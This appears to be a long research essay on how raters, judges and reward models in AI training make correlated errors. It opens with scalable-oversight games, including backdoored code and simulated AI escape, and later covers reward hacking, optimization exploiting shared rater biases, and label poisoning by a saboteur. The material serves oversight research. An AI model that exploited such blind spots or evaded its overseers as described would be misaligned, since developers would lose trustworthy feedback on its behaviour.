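Suppose the top model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and skill at the oversight game rises point for point with general ability. If overseeing and evading are equally hard, one step succeeds 9% of the time, while using an intermediate overseer to split the gap into two 200-point steps succeeds 6% of the time (24% × 24%). If overseeing is 400 points easier than evading, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 58% of the time (76% × 76%). In this example, the intermediate overseer helps only when overseeing is easier than evading.

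Engels and colleagues measured these skills in four games played by language models. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps for each game, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Join other players in identifying a secret killer | 13.5% |
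| Backdoor code | Spot a malicious function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The 51.7% estimate for debate is barely above chance, because a judge who guesses would be right half the time. The estimates for the other three games are much lower, but guessing almost never works in those games. The estimates fell further as the gap widened.

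These figures are not forecasts for a real system. The researchers tested single steps and calculated results for longer chains, assuming the trends they measured would continue. In practice, a failure at one step could make later failures more or less likely. The models also tried to evade oversight only because the researchers instructed them to. Their general ability scores came from Chatbot Arena, where users' tastes affect the rankings.

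More capable models won the backdoor game more often because they wrote more backdoors that worked. The overseer was no less likely to catch a working backdoor from a more capable model, so a stronger opponent is not always better at hiding.

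## How far raters make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how often language models make mistakes on the same items. There is much less evidence about people, and most of it comes from tasks other than rating chatbot answers.

### Condorcet's theorem and the effective number of raters

The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, describes the best case for asking several people. Suppose each voter has the same chance p of picking the right one of two answers, p is above 50%, and the votes are independent. A majority of three is then right with probability

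$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Suppose raters choose between two answers, make mistakes independently, and are each right with probability p. If p is above 50%, a majority vote is right more often than a single rater, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. When p is 70%, a majority of three raters is right 78% of the time, of nine raters 90%, and of 25 raters 98%. If p is below 50%, larger groups are wrong more often.

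Without independence, extra voters may add nothing. Nine people who all copy their answer from the same website are worth one voter. The *effective number of raters* places a real panel between these extremes. To calculate it, researchers record which items each rater got wrong and find r, the average correlation between two raters' errors. For k raters,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

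The formula is based on how much averaging reduces random error. If each rater's error has variance σ², the average error of k raters has variance σ²(1 + (k−1)r)/k, and the average error of n independent raters has variance σ²/n. The effective number is the n that makes these variances equal.

When r is 0, every rater counts in full, and when r is 1, the whole panel counts as one rater. At r = 0.39, three raters are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, nine to 2.2 and a hundred to 2.5. No panel can be equivalent to more than 1/r independent raters, which is about 2.6 here.

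### What three labelers added

Before InstructGPT, OpenAI used human feedback to train models that summarize Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a single labeler preferred the same summary as a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers did so 77% of the time. If the labelers' errors were independent, the majority would be expected to match the researcher about 81% of the time. The two extra labelers improved agreement by 5 percentage points instead of 9.

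Shared mistakes could explain the shortfall. Suppose all three labelers give the same answer for a common reason on some comparisons and vote independently on the rest. The common reason would have to decide their votes on about 44% of comparisons to bring the majority down to 77%. The three labelers would then be equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones.

But the researchers were also fallible, and they agreed with one another only 73% of the time on a related set of comparisons. If each comparison has a right answer and everyone errs independently, researchers who agree 73% of the time are each right about 84% of the time, and labelers who match them 72% of the time are right about 82% of the time. A majority of three such labelers would be right 92% of the time but would match a researcher only 78% of the time, because the researcher also makes mistakes. That is within a percentage point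 of the observed result, even though the calculation assumes no shared mistakes.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that when judges give scores, random error in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Comparing the judges with two references can remove this effect, but only if the references' errors are unrelated.

Varying difficulty can produce the same result. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Suppose half of the comparisons are easy, and a labeler matches the researcher on 90% of those and 54% of the others, for an average of 72%. If three such labelers judged each comparison independently, their majority would match the researcher on 97% of the easy comparisons and 56% of the hard ones, or 77% on average. The labelers' errors would have a correlation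 of 0.16 only because most errors would fall on the hard comparisons.

A model can learn to exploit a bias that labelers share, because the bias consistently favors one kind of answer. If labelers are merely guessing on hard comparisons, their errors have no such pattern for the model to learn. The agreement rates can't distinguish guessing from shared bias, and they count any mistake that labelers and researchers have in common as agreement.

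### When the labeler and the judge both miss a trick

Now take a labeler and a judge who each miss a certain trick 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their errors have correlation r, and each misses the trick with probability q, both miss it with probability

$$q^2 + r\,q(1-q)$$

At r = 0.39, this is 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16, or about 10%. Out of 1,000 answers that use the trick, about 102 get past both people instead of 40.

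Separating the roles is still worthwhile in this example, because one person doing both jobs might miss the trick in all 200 cases. But anyone who assumes the labeler and judge make mistakes independently would considerably overestimate the protection. The 0.39 figure comes from a panel of language models, and the correlation between a real labeler and a real judge could be higher or lower.

### Model panels worth two or three votes

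That panel had nine models from seven developers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave them 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes.

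All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Difficulty explains little of the gap between the real and predicted accuracy. When Kohli grouped the items by how much the 100 people disagreed about them, the grouping accounted for 7% of the gap, or 13.5% with finer groups. Choosing models from different companies did not do much to reduce shared errors, since each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different developers. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their errors became slightly more similar.

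Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This suggests that people make more varied mistakes than models do, but the comparison favors people. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels from the pooled answers of all 100 people instead of following the same ten annotators throughout, which assumes that annotators are interchangeable. The estimate therefore applies to randomly chosen annotators, and ten labels from a small team that shares training and a chat room could be worth fewer independent votes. Kohli also used the pooled answers as the reference, so a mistake made by most of the 100 people counted as the right answer.

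Other panels of models have given similar results. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that choose the better of two chatbot answers, which is closer to a labeler's job. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labeling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
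| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 models was worth only about two independent votes when answers counted as right or wrong. The same panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.75 people when measured by how closely it reproduced the range of human opinion on each item.

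A panel with a higher effective number can be less accurate. The three frontier models in the table were right about 92% of the time but tended to make their mistakes together. Combining six frontier models with five small ones raised the effective number to 3.83, but the majority of that panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. They also found that when errors are concentrated in one part of a panel, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

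The best rater to add to a panel may be a slightly less accurate one who makes different mistakes. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with models that ranked 15th or lower. The right replacements made the panels' errors more varied and raised their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the models they removed had mostly duplicated one another. A developer could likewise choose human judges who catch what the labelers miss, rather than those with the highest individual scores.

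### Shared errors among people

Raters in one group can agree with each other and still disagree with another group. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examined ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the experts' average had almost no correlation with the crowdworkers' average, between 0.006 and 0.072 depending on which quality of the summaries they were rating.

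The experts' ratings varied with which of 16 systems had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article being summarized and showed no detectable difference between the systems. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores before the second, so their greater experience may not be the only reason the groups differed. Narayanan does not claim to know which group was right.

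A developer who used only the crowdworkers would have found their ratings reliable by the usual statistics, since those measure agreement within a group. An expert judge would have revealed the problem. But the two groups may not have been judging the same quality, so the near-zero correlation between their ratings does not show that their errors are independent.

Experts also disagree with one another. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyzes 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers. Two crowdworkers and two experts rated each pair, and the experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Disagreement this common makes it unlikely that all experts share the same habits, but it also makes a single expert a poor reference for measuring anyone else's errors.

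The clearest evidence that people err in the same direction comes from medical images. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Groups deciding by majority vote missed more, and the miss rate rose as the group grew from one student to three, five and seven. This is Condorcet's theorem in reverse, since the average student was more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell.

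Rarity causes this because people who seldom see a positive case become more inclined to answer no. The same may happen to people who check chatbot answers. If only a few answers contain invented citations, labelers and judges may both stop expecting them, although nobody in this study rated text.

Epping and colleagues found a simple way to reduce the effect. On a platform for labeling medical images, they kept cancerous cells at 20% of the real images but varied their share of the practice images, on which annotators received feedback. Annotators missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images showed them. Developers could similarly mix more answers with known flaws into the judge's work. But practice items can also spread a bias, because everyone who receives the same feedback adjusts in the same direction.

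### Where shared mistakes come from

Raters can make the same mistakes because they read the same instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets whose questions crowdworkers wrote after reading a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples for a dataset followed the same simple wording pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions the crowdworkers wrote. For one dataset, 36% of the examples asked for someone's name in nearly the same words, and so did 57% to 60% of the crowdworkers' questions. The researchers compared instructions with and without examples for two datasets, and the pattern was much less common when the instructions had no examples.

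These crowdworkers were acting as demonstrators, and replacing them would not have removed the pattern as long as the new writers read the same examples. Geva and colleagues' study of annotator habits suggested having different people write the training data and the test, but a test by new writers with the old instructions would still contain mostly questions that followed the pattern. Those questions were easier for small models that Parmar and colleagues trained only on questions of the same kind. The models' average score was 55.9 on test questions that followed the pattern and 42.2 on those that did not. Larger models were less sensitive to the pattern.

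Developers also select for agreement. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labelers partly on how often they agreed with its researchers, and Nvidia's filter kept the three most similar ratings of each answer. In the earlier summarization project, 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, and the researchers used disagreements to help labelers improve. They also dismissed the lowest performers, although leaving out labelers with poorer agreement did not make the reward model more accurate.

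Many people take length, confidence and fluency as signs of quality without being trained to. To test sensitivity to small improvements, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make minor corrections to summaries, then asked other people to choose between the old and new versions. The people choosing had a mild preference for length. They preferred the corrected version 84.1% of the time overall, but only 76.4% of the time when the correction had made the summary shorter. The larger reward model had a stronger preference for length. It preferred the corrected version almost as often overall, 82.8% of the time, but only 62.6% of the time when the correction had made the summary shorter.

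When reviewers share a bias, repeated checks can make developers too confident in a label. In *JABER*, a paper on quality control for annotation, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a longer but worse answer that one reviewer after another approves. Suppose developers believe that a reviewer approves 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. If they start at even odds, one approval raises their confidence in the label to 80%, two raise it to 94% and three to 98%. But if every reviewer approves whichever label favors the longer answer, the approvals provide no information and the developers' confidence should stay at 50%. Yang and colleagues prove that this mistake can lead to almost complete confidence in a wrong label. They recommend allowing for both possibilities, that the reviewers are accurate and that they share a bias, and sometimes asking for a fresh label instead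 of another review.

Splitting the roles does not by itself remove any of these causes. A new judge may have read the same guidelines, passed the same screening test and learned the same respect for a confident tone. People in different roles may even consult the same chatbot. To make their errors less similar, developers would have to vary what these people know, what they can check or how they are chosen.

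### Why optimization makes the overlap worse

Researchers usually measure correlations on a fixed set of items, but training a model changes which items its raters see. Suppose again that the labeler and the judge each miss 20% of flawed answers, with a correlation of 0.39. Before training, the model has many kinds of flaws, and the judge misses 20% of them. Training then discourages the flaws that the labeler catches and strengthens those she misses until, in the extreme case, only those are left.

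If the labeler's and judge's errors were independent, the judge would miss 20% of the flaws the labeler missed. At a correlation of 0.39, each person still misses 20% of all the original flaws, but both miss the same 10.2%, so the judge misses 51% of the flaws the labeler missed.

Raters can also have a low average correlation and still all fail on a small set of items. Suppose five raters err independently on 99% of answers, with an error rate of 20%, but the other 1% fool all five. The average correlation is only about 0.04, and the panel is equivalent to 4.3 independent raters. If a model learns to produce mostly answers like that 1%, it can fool all five nearly every time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the method, similarly says that reward models must be reliable on the answers that optimization will reach as well as on the answers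 people have already labeled.

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much a search can gain from shared errors. A model writes K answers, and a panel's average score decides which one to keep. If the judges' errors have standard deviation σ and no unusually heavy tails, the expected overstatement of the chosen answer's quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

apart from any constant offset in the scores. With σ = 1 and a correlation of 0.39, the limits are:

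| Panel | Best of 32 answers | Best of 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Eight judges | 1.80 | 2.54 |
| Unlimited judges | 1.64 | 2.33 |

These are upper limits, so the real overstatement may be smaller. But they show how a longer search can cancel the benefit of a larger panel. Eight judges choosing among 1,024 answers have almost the same limit as one judge choosing among 32. Adding judges beyond eight helps very little, because averaging removes individual errors but not the shared one.

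Disagreement among the judges does not reveal the shared error either. If all of them overrate an answer by 2 points, their scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the judges' scores can distinguish these cases. Developers need outside evidence of quality, such as a program that checks the answer or a judge whose errors have different causes.

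### Reward models as a test case

Researchers have tested this on *ensembles*, groups of reward models whose scores they combine. An ensemble should be harder to exploit if a trick that fools one reward model fails on the others.

Labelers do not share some of the reward model's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers to optimize an early reward model more and more strongly. Labelers liked the results better at first, but eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries they liked less. The people who judged the summaries came from the team whose choices had trained the reward model, and they could still see the decline. Labelers can therefore notice this kind of failure without a separate judge, though one may be needed for mistakes that the reward model learned from the labelers.

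In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They started with five language models that differed only in their pretraining random seed, then trained each one five times on the same feedback data. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Their errors on unusual answers were therefore not all the same, so combining them in an ensemble could help.

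They helped to some extent. The researchers used reward models to choose among several summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the original summarizer.

| Who chose the summary | How often it beat the original model's |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five from the same initial training run | 87.3% |
| Five from different initial training runs | 90.0% |

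Diversity was more useful at an early stage than when added later. The experiment involved only models, but for human raters this would suggest that people with different backgrounds are more valuable than several from one training program.

Stronger optimization exposed mistakes that the five shared. When the researchers trained a chatbot on the combined score for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Training a summarizer for general quality doubled the length of its summaries and made it copy more from the original post. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, which reduces the risk of getting one wrong.

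The reward models had seen few answers like these. Disagreement between the models signaled uncertainty on answers close to their training data, but on answers far from it, the models all extended the same pattern in the same direction. The list-writing habit is especially troubling because the human choices showed no sign of a preference for lists. An audit of the labels would have missed the habit, but someone who read a sample of the trained model's answers would almost certainly have noticed it.

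Later work supports this explanation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding unbiased reward models to an ensemble brings the trained model closer to the one that the true reward ranks highest. If the reward models share a bias, the trained model instead approaches the one that their biased average ranks highest. In Afrin and Shihab's own test on mathematics problems, five judges chose a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges, and no weighting of their scores clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so this was a narrow test.

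Eisenstein and colleagues trained all their reward models for a given task on the same data, so every model in the ensemble could have learned the same flaws in the human choices. The experiment therefore can't show how much protection a developer would gain by training reward models on data from separate groups of labelers.

It does contain a rough comparison between two kinds of judge. The larger reward model that scored the results was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles. The researchers then repeated the main evaluations using PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those preferences, as the judge. Ensembles helped according to both sets of scores, but PaLM 2's scores showed more exploitation, with answers getting worse as the chatbot moved further from its starting point. The reward model that shared the ensembles' training data had overestimated how well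 the training was going.

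## Whether people in separate roles stay independent

Raters with different habits can still lose their independence once the work begins. They may talk to each other, earn more by agreeing, or ask the same chatbot. Sometimes one person does work that the pipeline's records credit to two people.

### The network behind the accounts

*The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016) found that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website for small paid tasks such as labeling images, were not independent of each other. Researchers often treated them as independent because workers can't message each other on the site. From 2013 to 2015, Gray, Ali and colleagues collected 1,364 surveys from workers on MTurk and three other platforms, and interviewed 118 workers in India.

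The workers helped each other open accounts and avoid scams, and they phoned each other when a good task appeared. The researchers also posted an MTurk task that asked people to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. Of the 4,856 responses, 41% were from people who had found it through online forums and 36% from people who had used MTurk's own search.

Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, mapped which MTurk workers communicated with each other. They paid workers $1 to choose a nickname, exchange nicknames with workers they knew and enter the ones they received. The 10,354 participants were roughly the whole active workforce at the time. Of them, 1,389 (13.4%) had at least one link to another worker, and 994 of those belonged to a single connected group. Workers used forums for about 90% of the 5,268 links, and mostly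 discussed tasks there. The count is approximate, because workers may have left out some contacts and the task may have prompted new ones.

Two workers picked at random had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a direct link, but the people who take a given task are not a random sample. Linked workers tended to live in the same country and prefer the same kinds of task, and they found the researchers' task sooner than other workers did. They also had slightly better records, and 11.4% of them held MTurk's "Masters" status, which employers treat as a sign of quality, compared with 6.9% of other workers. About 20% of Masters were linked to someone, so a developer who hires only Masters gets a more connected team.

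### Help, borrowed accounts and shared answers

Much of this contact has little effect on anyone's judgment. A tip that a task pays well affects who does it but not how they answer. Advice about confusing instructions has more effect because everyone who receives it will interpret the task the same way, like the labelers in InstructGPT's chat room. About 10% of the workers Gray and colleagues surveyed said they typically asked a forum, friend or relative when they did not understand the instructions.

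Some workers did each other's tasks. A married couple, whom the researchers call Poonam and Sanjay, worked on Microsoft's internal platform. Poonam took language tasks, such as evaluating search queries, and Sanjay took visual ones, which probably improved the work. But if a developer had hired one of them to write demonstrations and the other to label answers, Poonam might have done both jobs while the records showed two people.

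Account trading also makes the records unreliable. A student called Joseph could not register with MTurk because his identity papers showed an old address. He bought an account, which MTurk soon suspended, then rented another for 20% of his earnings from a man he had met on Facebook. Another student paid 1,000 rupees for an account and some training. These two cases do not show how common account trading was.

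Technical checks can miss such arrangements. One group of friends lived near each other and discussed their tasks by phone and video. Each used a separate internet connection because they feared that sharing one might get their accounts suspended, so they would have looked unrelated to a developer.

Neither study measured how often workers gave each other answers, though Yin and colleagues raise the possibility. Gray and colleagues suggest offering two kinds of work, one open to collaboration and one that explicitly requires independent answers, such as producing training data for machine learning. They also found less collaboration on Microsoft's platform, possibly because it hired workers through separate vendors. A developer who recruits labelers and judges through different vendors may likewise reduce collaboration between them.

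### Paying people to agree

People are more likely to coordinate their answers when they are paid for agreeing. Preference data have no correct labels to check against, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, so developers are often tempted to pay for agreement. *Peer prediction* schemes pay each person according to how their report compares with others'. These payments make honesty the best choice for anyone who expects the others to be honest.

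Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested such a scheme on MTurk with a game about Halloween. Three players visit the same house, which is equally likely to be one of two types. In one type, 20% of the candies are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears. In the other, 70% are M&M's. Each player secretly receives one candy and then claims to have received one kind or the other. The payment depends on the player's own claim and that of another player chosen at random:

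| Player's claim | The other claims M&M's | The other claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

A player who receives M&M's is probably at the house that gives out more of them, so the chance that another player also received M&M's is about 59%. If the others are honest, this player earns an average of 0.59 × $1.50 + 0.41 × $0.10, or about $0.92, by telling the truth and about $0.67 by lying. A player with gummy bears also earns more by being honest. But if all three players claim M&M's every time, each earns $1.50, and no one can learn anything about the house from their claims.

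Many players discovered this even though they couldn't talk and saw only a summary of the others' claims in earlier rounds. Over 20 rounds, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while only about 5% of games ended with everyone being honest. The researchers then tried two payment rules in four-player games that made unanimous claims less attractive. Players mostly stopped making them, but they didn't settle on honesty in any game. When people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, two-thirds were honest throughout.

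The flat payment would probably work less well for labelers. Honesty took no effort in the game, but carefully comparing two long answers can take several minutes, and a labeler on flat pay may not bother. Peer prediction has also done better elsewhere. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) describes an experimental polling platform where it could perform about as well as prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes.

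In preference labeling, labelers could agree without judging the answers by always choosing the first one. Developers can prevent this by showing the answers in a different order to each labeler. A rule such as "choose the longer answer" is harder to stop, because it works in any order and takes only seconds to apply. Some newer payment schemes reward only the agreement that exceeds what two raters would reach on unrelated items. This removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but raters who all choose by length are still rewarded. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes examined coordination on such low-information signals, using simulations based on three million assessments from online courses.

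Even without a formal incentive scheme, screening labelers for agreement, as OpenAI and Scale AI did, gives them a reason to guess what others will choose. If most labelers trust confident citations, one who opens the sources spends more time on each answer and looks less reliable for disagreeing with the rest.

### When two people must approve

The *four-eyes principle* requires two people to approve a decision. Governments and companies use it against corruption because they assume that bribing two people is harder than bribing one. Laboratory tests show that the principle can fail when the two people can influence each other.

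In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), 192 participants played a bribery game in Munich. A client could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then grant a favor that gave the client 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. Some clients faced one official and others faced two, who first chose separately. If the two disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for one minute, and the honest choice applied if they didn't reach an agreement.

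If the officials decided independently, a second official could only reduce corruption. Suppose each would go along with a certain bribe 25% of the time. Both would then do so only about 6% of the time. The results were very different:

| Who decided | Successful corrupt deals |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% |
| Two officials sharing the bribe | 42% |

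Schikora analyzed the chat messages and found that arguments about profit displaced concern for the public. The same people played together for ten rounds, and pairs seemed better than individuals at seeing that returning favors would bring more bribes.

Li, Bühren and Frank (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, studied 504 students in China and Germany and also found more corruption in groups, although German women were less corrupt in groups than alone. The principle worked better in one version of an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), *Do two bribe less than one?*, which required two people to decide on the briber's side. This requirement reduced bribes when the game was repeated, but made no difference when it was played once.

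Bribery is an imperfect comparison for a model that exploits its raters. The officials knew they were harming the public and earned money by doing so, whereas an honest labeler who approves an invented citation doesn't know it is invented and gains nothing from it. Flattery is somewhat like a bribe, but it rewards the user more than it does an outside labeler. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how often the same answer will fool two honest people.

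They are more relevant to review within a vendor. If a worker and a reviewer both earn more when items pass quickly, they share an interest in approving poor work, much as the two officials shared an interest in the bribe. Developers could reduce this risk by having the reviewer record a verdict before seeing the worker's, and by not paying reviewers based on how much they approve.

### How often people use chatbots

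Two people who never communicate can still give the same answer if they ask the same chatbot. Estimates of chatbot use vary widely by platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) describes a five-minute survey about drones, given in July and August 2025 to 50 people on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and 49 on MTurk. Using keystrokes, pasted text and other signs, the researchers flagged 8% of the Prolific group and 84% of the MTurk group for using a language model in at least one written answer. The samples were small, and the researchers could not confirm individual cases.

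A larger study, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, found a similar figure for Prolific. Of 928 participants between May and July 2025, about 9% submitted answers they seemed not to have written themselves, despite measures to deter this. Occasional chatbot use is more common. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third admitted using language models for some of their survey work.

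Some of these accounts may also belong to the same person. Flagged participants in the larger study were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant. In Xu and Malkin's MTurk group, 41% had closely related internet addresses. Families and shared networks could explain some of this, but so could one person running several accounts.

Fully automated participants seem less common. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of AI agents on most platforms. On MTurk, 16% of responses looked automated, but they resembled those of old-fashioned scripted bots. Modern agents could be harder to notice. Phelim Bradley, the head of Prolific, writes that when a team ran such agents through a survey, the agents scored at or above the human average on nearly every quality measure.

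These studies tested survey participants, not people who rate AI answers. Summarizing a text is closer to a demonstrator's job. In earlier work cited by Xu and Malkin, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used language models to do it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers until March 2026. Of 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Fourteen of those 44 noticed them partly because different workers had submitted very similar text.

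Labelers who use chatbots are harder to detect than demonstrators who do. A demonstrator has to paste or retype the chatbot's text, which leaves a trace, but a labeler can ask the chatbot which of two answers is better and click on that one.

Deterrence has had mixed results. Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in a Prolific group they had asked not to use AI, but they flagged only four people in the ordinary group, so the difference could be due to chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, both chatbot use and answer quality fell. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, have registered a trial of whether pay, penalties and technical barriers change people's behavior.

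### One chatbot in every role

If a labeler and a judge rely on the same chatbot, each can become more accurate while more flawed answers get past both of them. Suppose each misses 20% of flawed answers when working alone. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. If they instead adopt the verdicts of a chatbot that misses 10%, each misses half as many as before, but they miss the same ones, so 10% get past both.

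Partial use reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each person consults the chatbot on a random half of the answers, each misses 15% of the flaws and both miss 4.5%. Each person is considerably more accurate than without the chatbot, but slightly more flaws get past both of them.

If the demonstrator also uses the chatbot, all three roles depend on the same judgment, as they did when one contractor did all three jobs. This can happen even if the developer keeps the three people apart. For example, a chatbot that treats confident citations as reliable may put them in the demonstrations, recommend them to the labeler and tell the judge they are sound.

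This can happen even when developers openly allow chatbots. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues had people label a small "gold" set of comparisons, letting them consult leading chatbots but not rely on them entirely. A group of language models labeled a larger "silver" set, using some of the human labels as examples. The researchers trained reward models on the silver set and used the gold set to choose the best version. If the annotators' chatbots and the labeling models tended to make the same mistake, it could appear in both the training data and the test data.

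The researchers required annotators to check facts with a search engine and run code to see whether it worked. They also combined the verdicts of several models to limit the bias of any one of them. Searching and running code are especially useful because they provide new evidence, while a second chatbot may just repeat the first one's mistake.

The risk is greatest when the chatbot is related to the model in training. Both may have learned the same false claim, so one will not correct the other. The chatbot may also favor answers written in its own style, as GPT-4 tends to do. Suppose the chatbot misses 10% of flaws in general but 50% of the flaws typical of the model in training. A labeler and a judge who both follow the chatbot will then miss the same half of these typical flaws, which matter most, and training will reinforce the ones they miss.

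Developers could decide which roles may use which tools, and record when people use them. Choosing chatbots from different companies helps only partly, since the nine models Kohli studied came from seven developers and still shared many errors. Having judges work without chatbots may be the most practical option, because they usually assess far fewer answers than labelers do. Judges could then catch mistakes that the labeler's chatbot missed.

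### A single malicious annotator

Role separation and review were designed to guard against deliberate cheating, and they are better suited to that than to catching shared mistakes. Other labelers can outvote a saboteur, and a reviewer who does not share her aim has no reason to approve her work.

Scattered sabotage also has to affect many labels to do much damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted increasing shares of the training labels for reward models with up to 2 billion parameters. The reward signal lost half its strength only when one-sixth to one-third of the labels were corrupt. If 40 labelers share the work equally, about seven would have to cheat to reach even the lower figure. But the models' scores on the usual accuracy test barely changed, so a developer relying on it would not have noticed the damage.

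An attack on one rare topic or trigger phrase could need far fewer labels, because it only has to affect the examples that contain that topic or phrase. A labeler who gets all the medical questions controls the labels on that subject, however large the rest of the team is. Assigning several people to each topic removes this control unless they cooperate.

Asking labelers to confirm their recorded choices may not help much. In another experiment, Wu secretly swapped people's preferences, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. So if someone altered the records, the original labelers might approve the changes.

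Labelers who rely on the same chatbot could corrupt as many labels as a large conspiracy would, without intending any harm. If half of the 40 labelers copied a chatbot that was wrong on a third of comparisons, those mistakes alone would make up a sixth of all labels. Unlike scattered sabotage, they could all favor the same kind of answer, which would give the model a consistent weakness to exploit.
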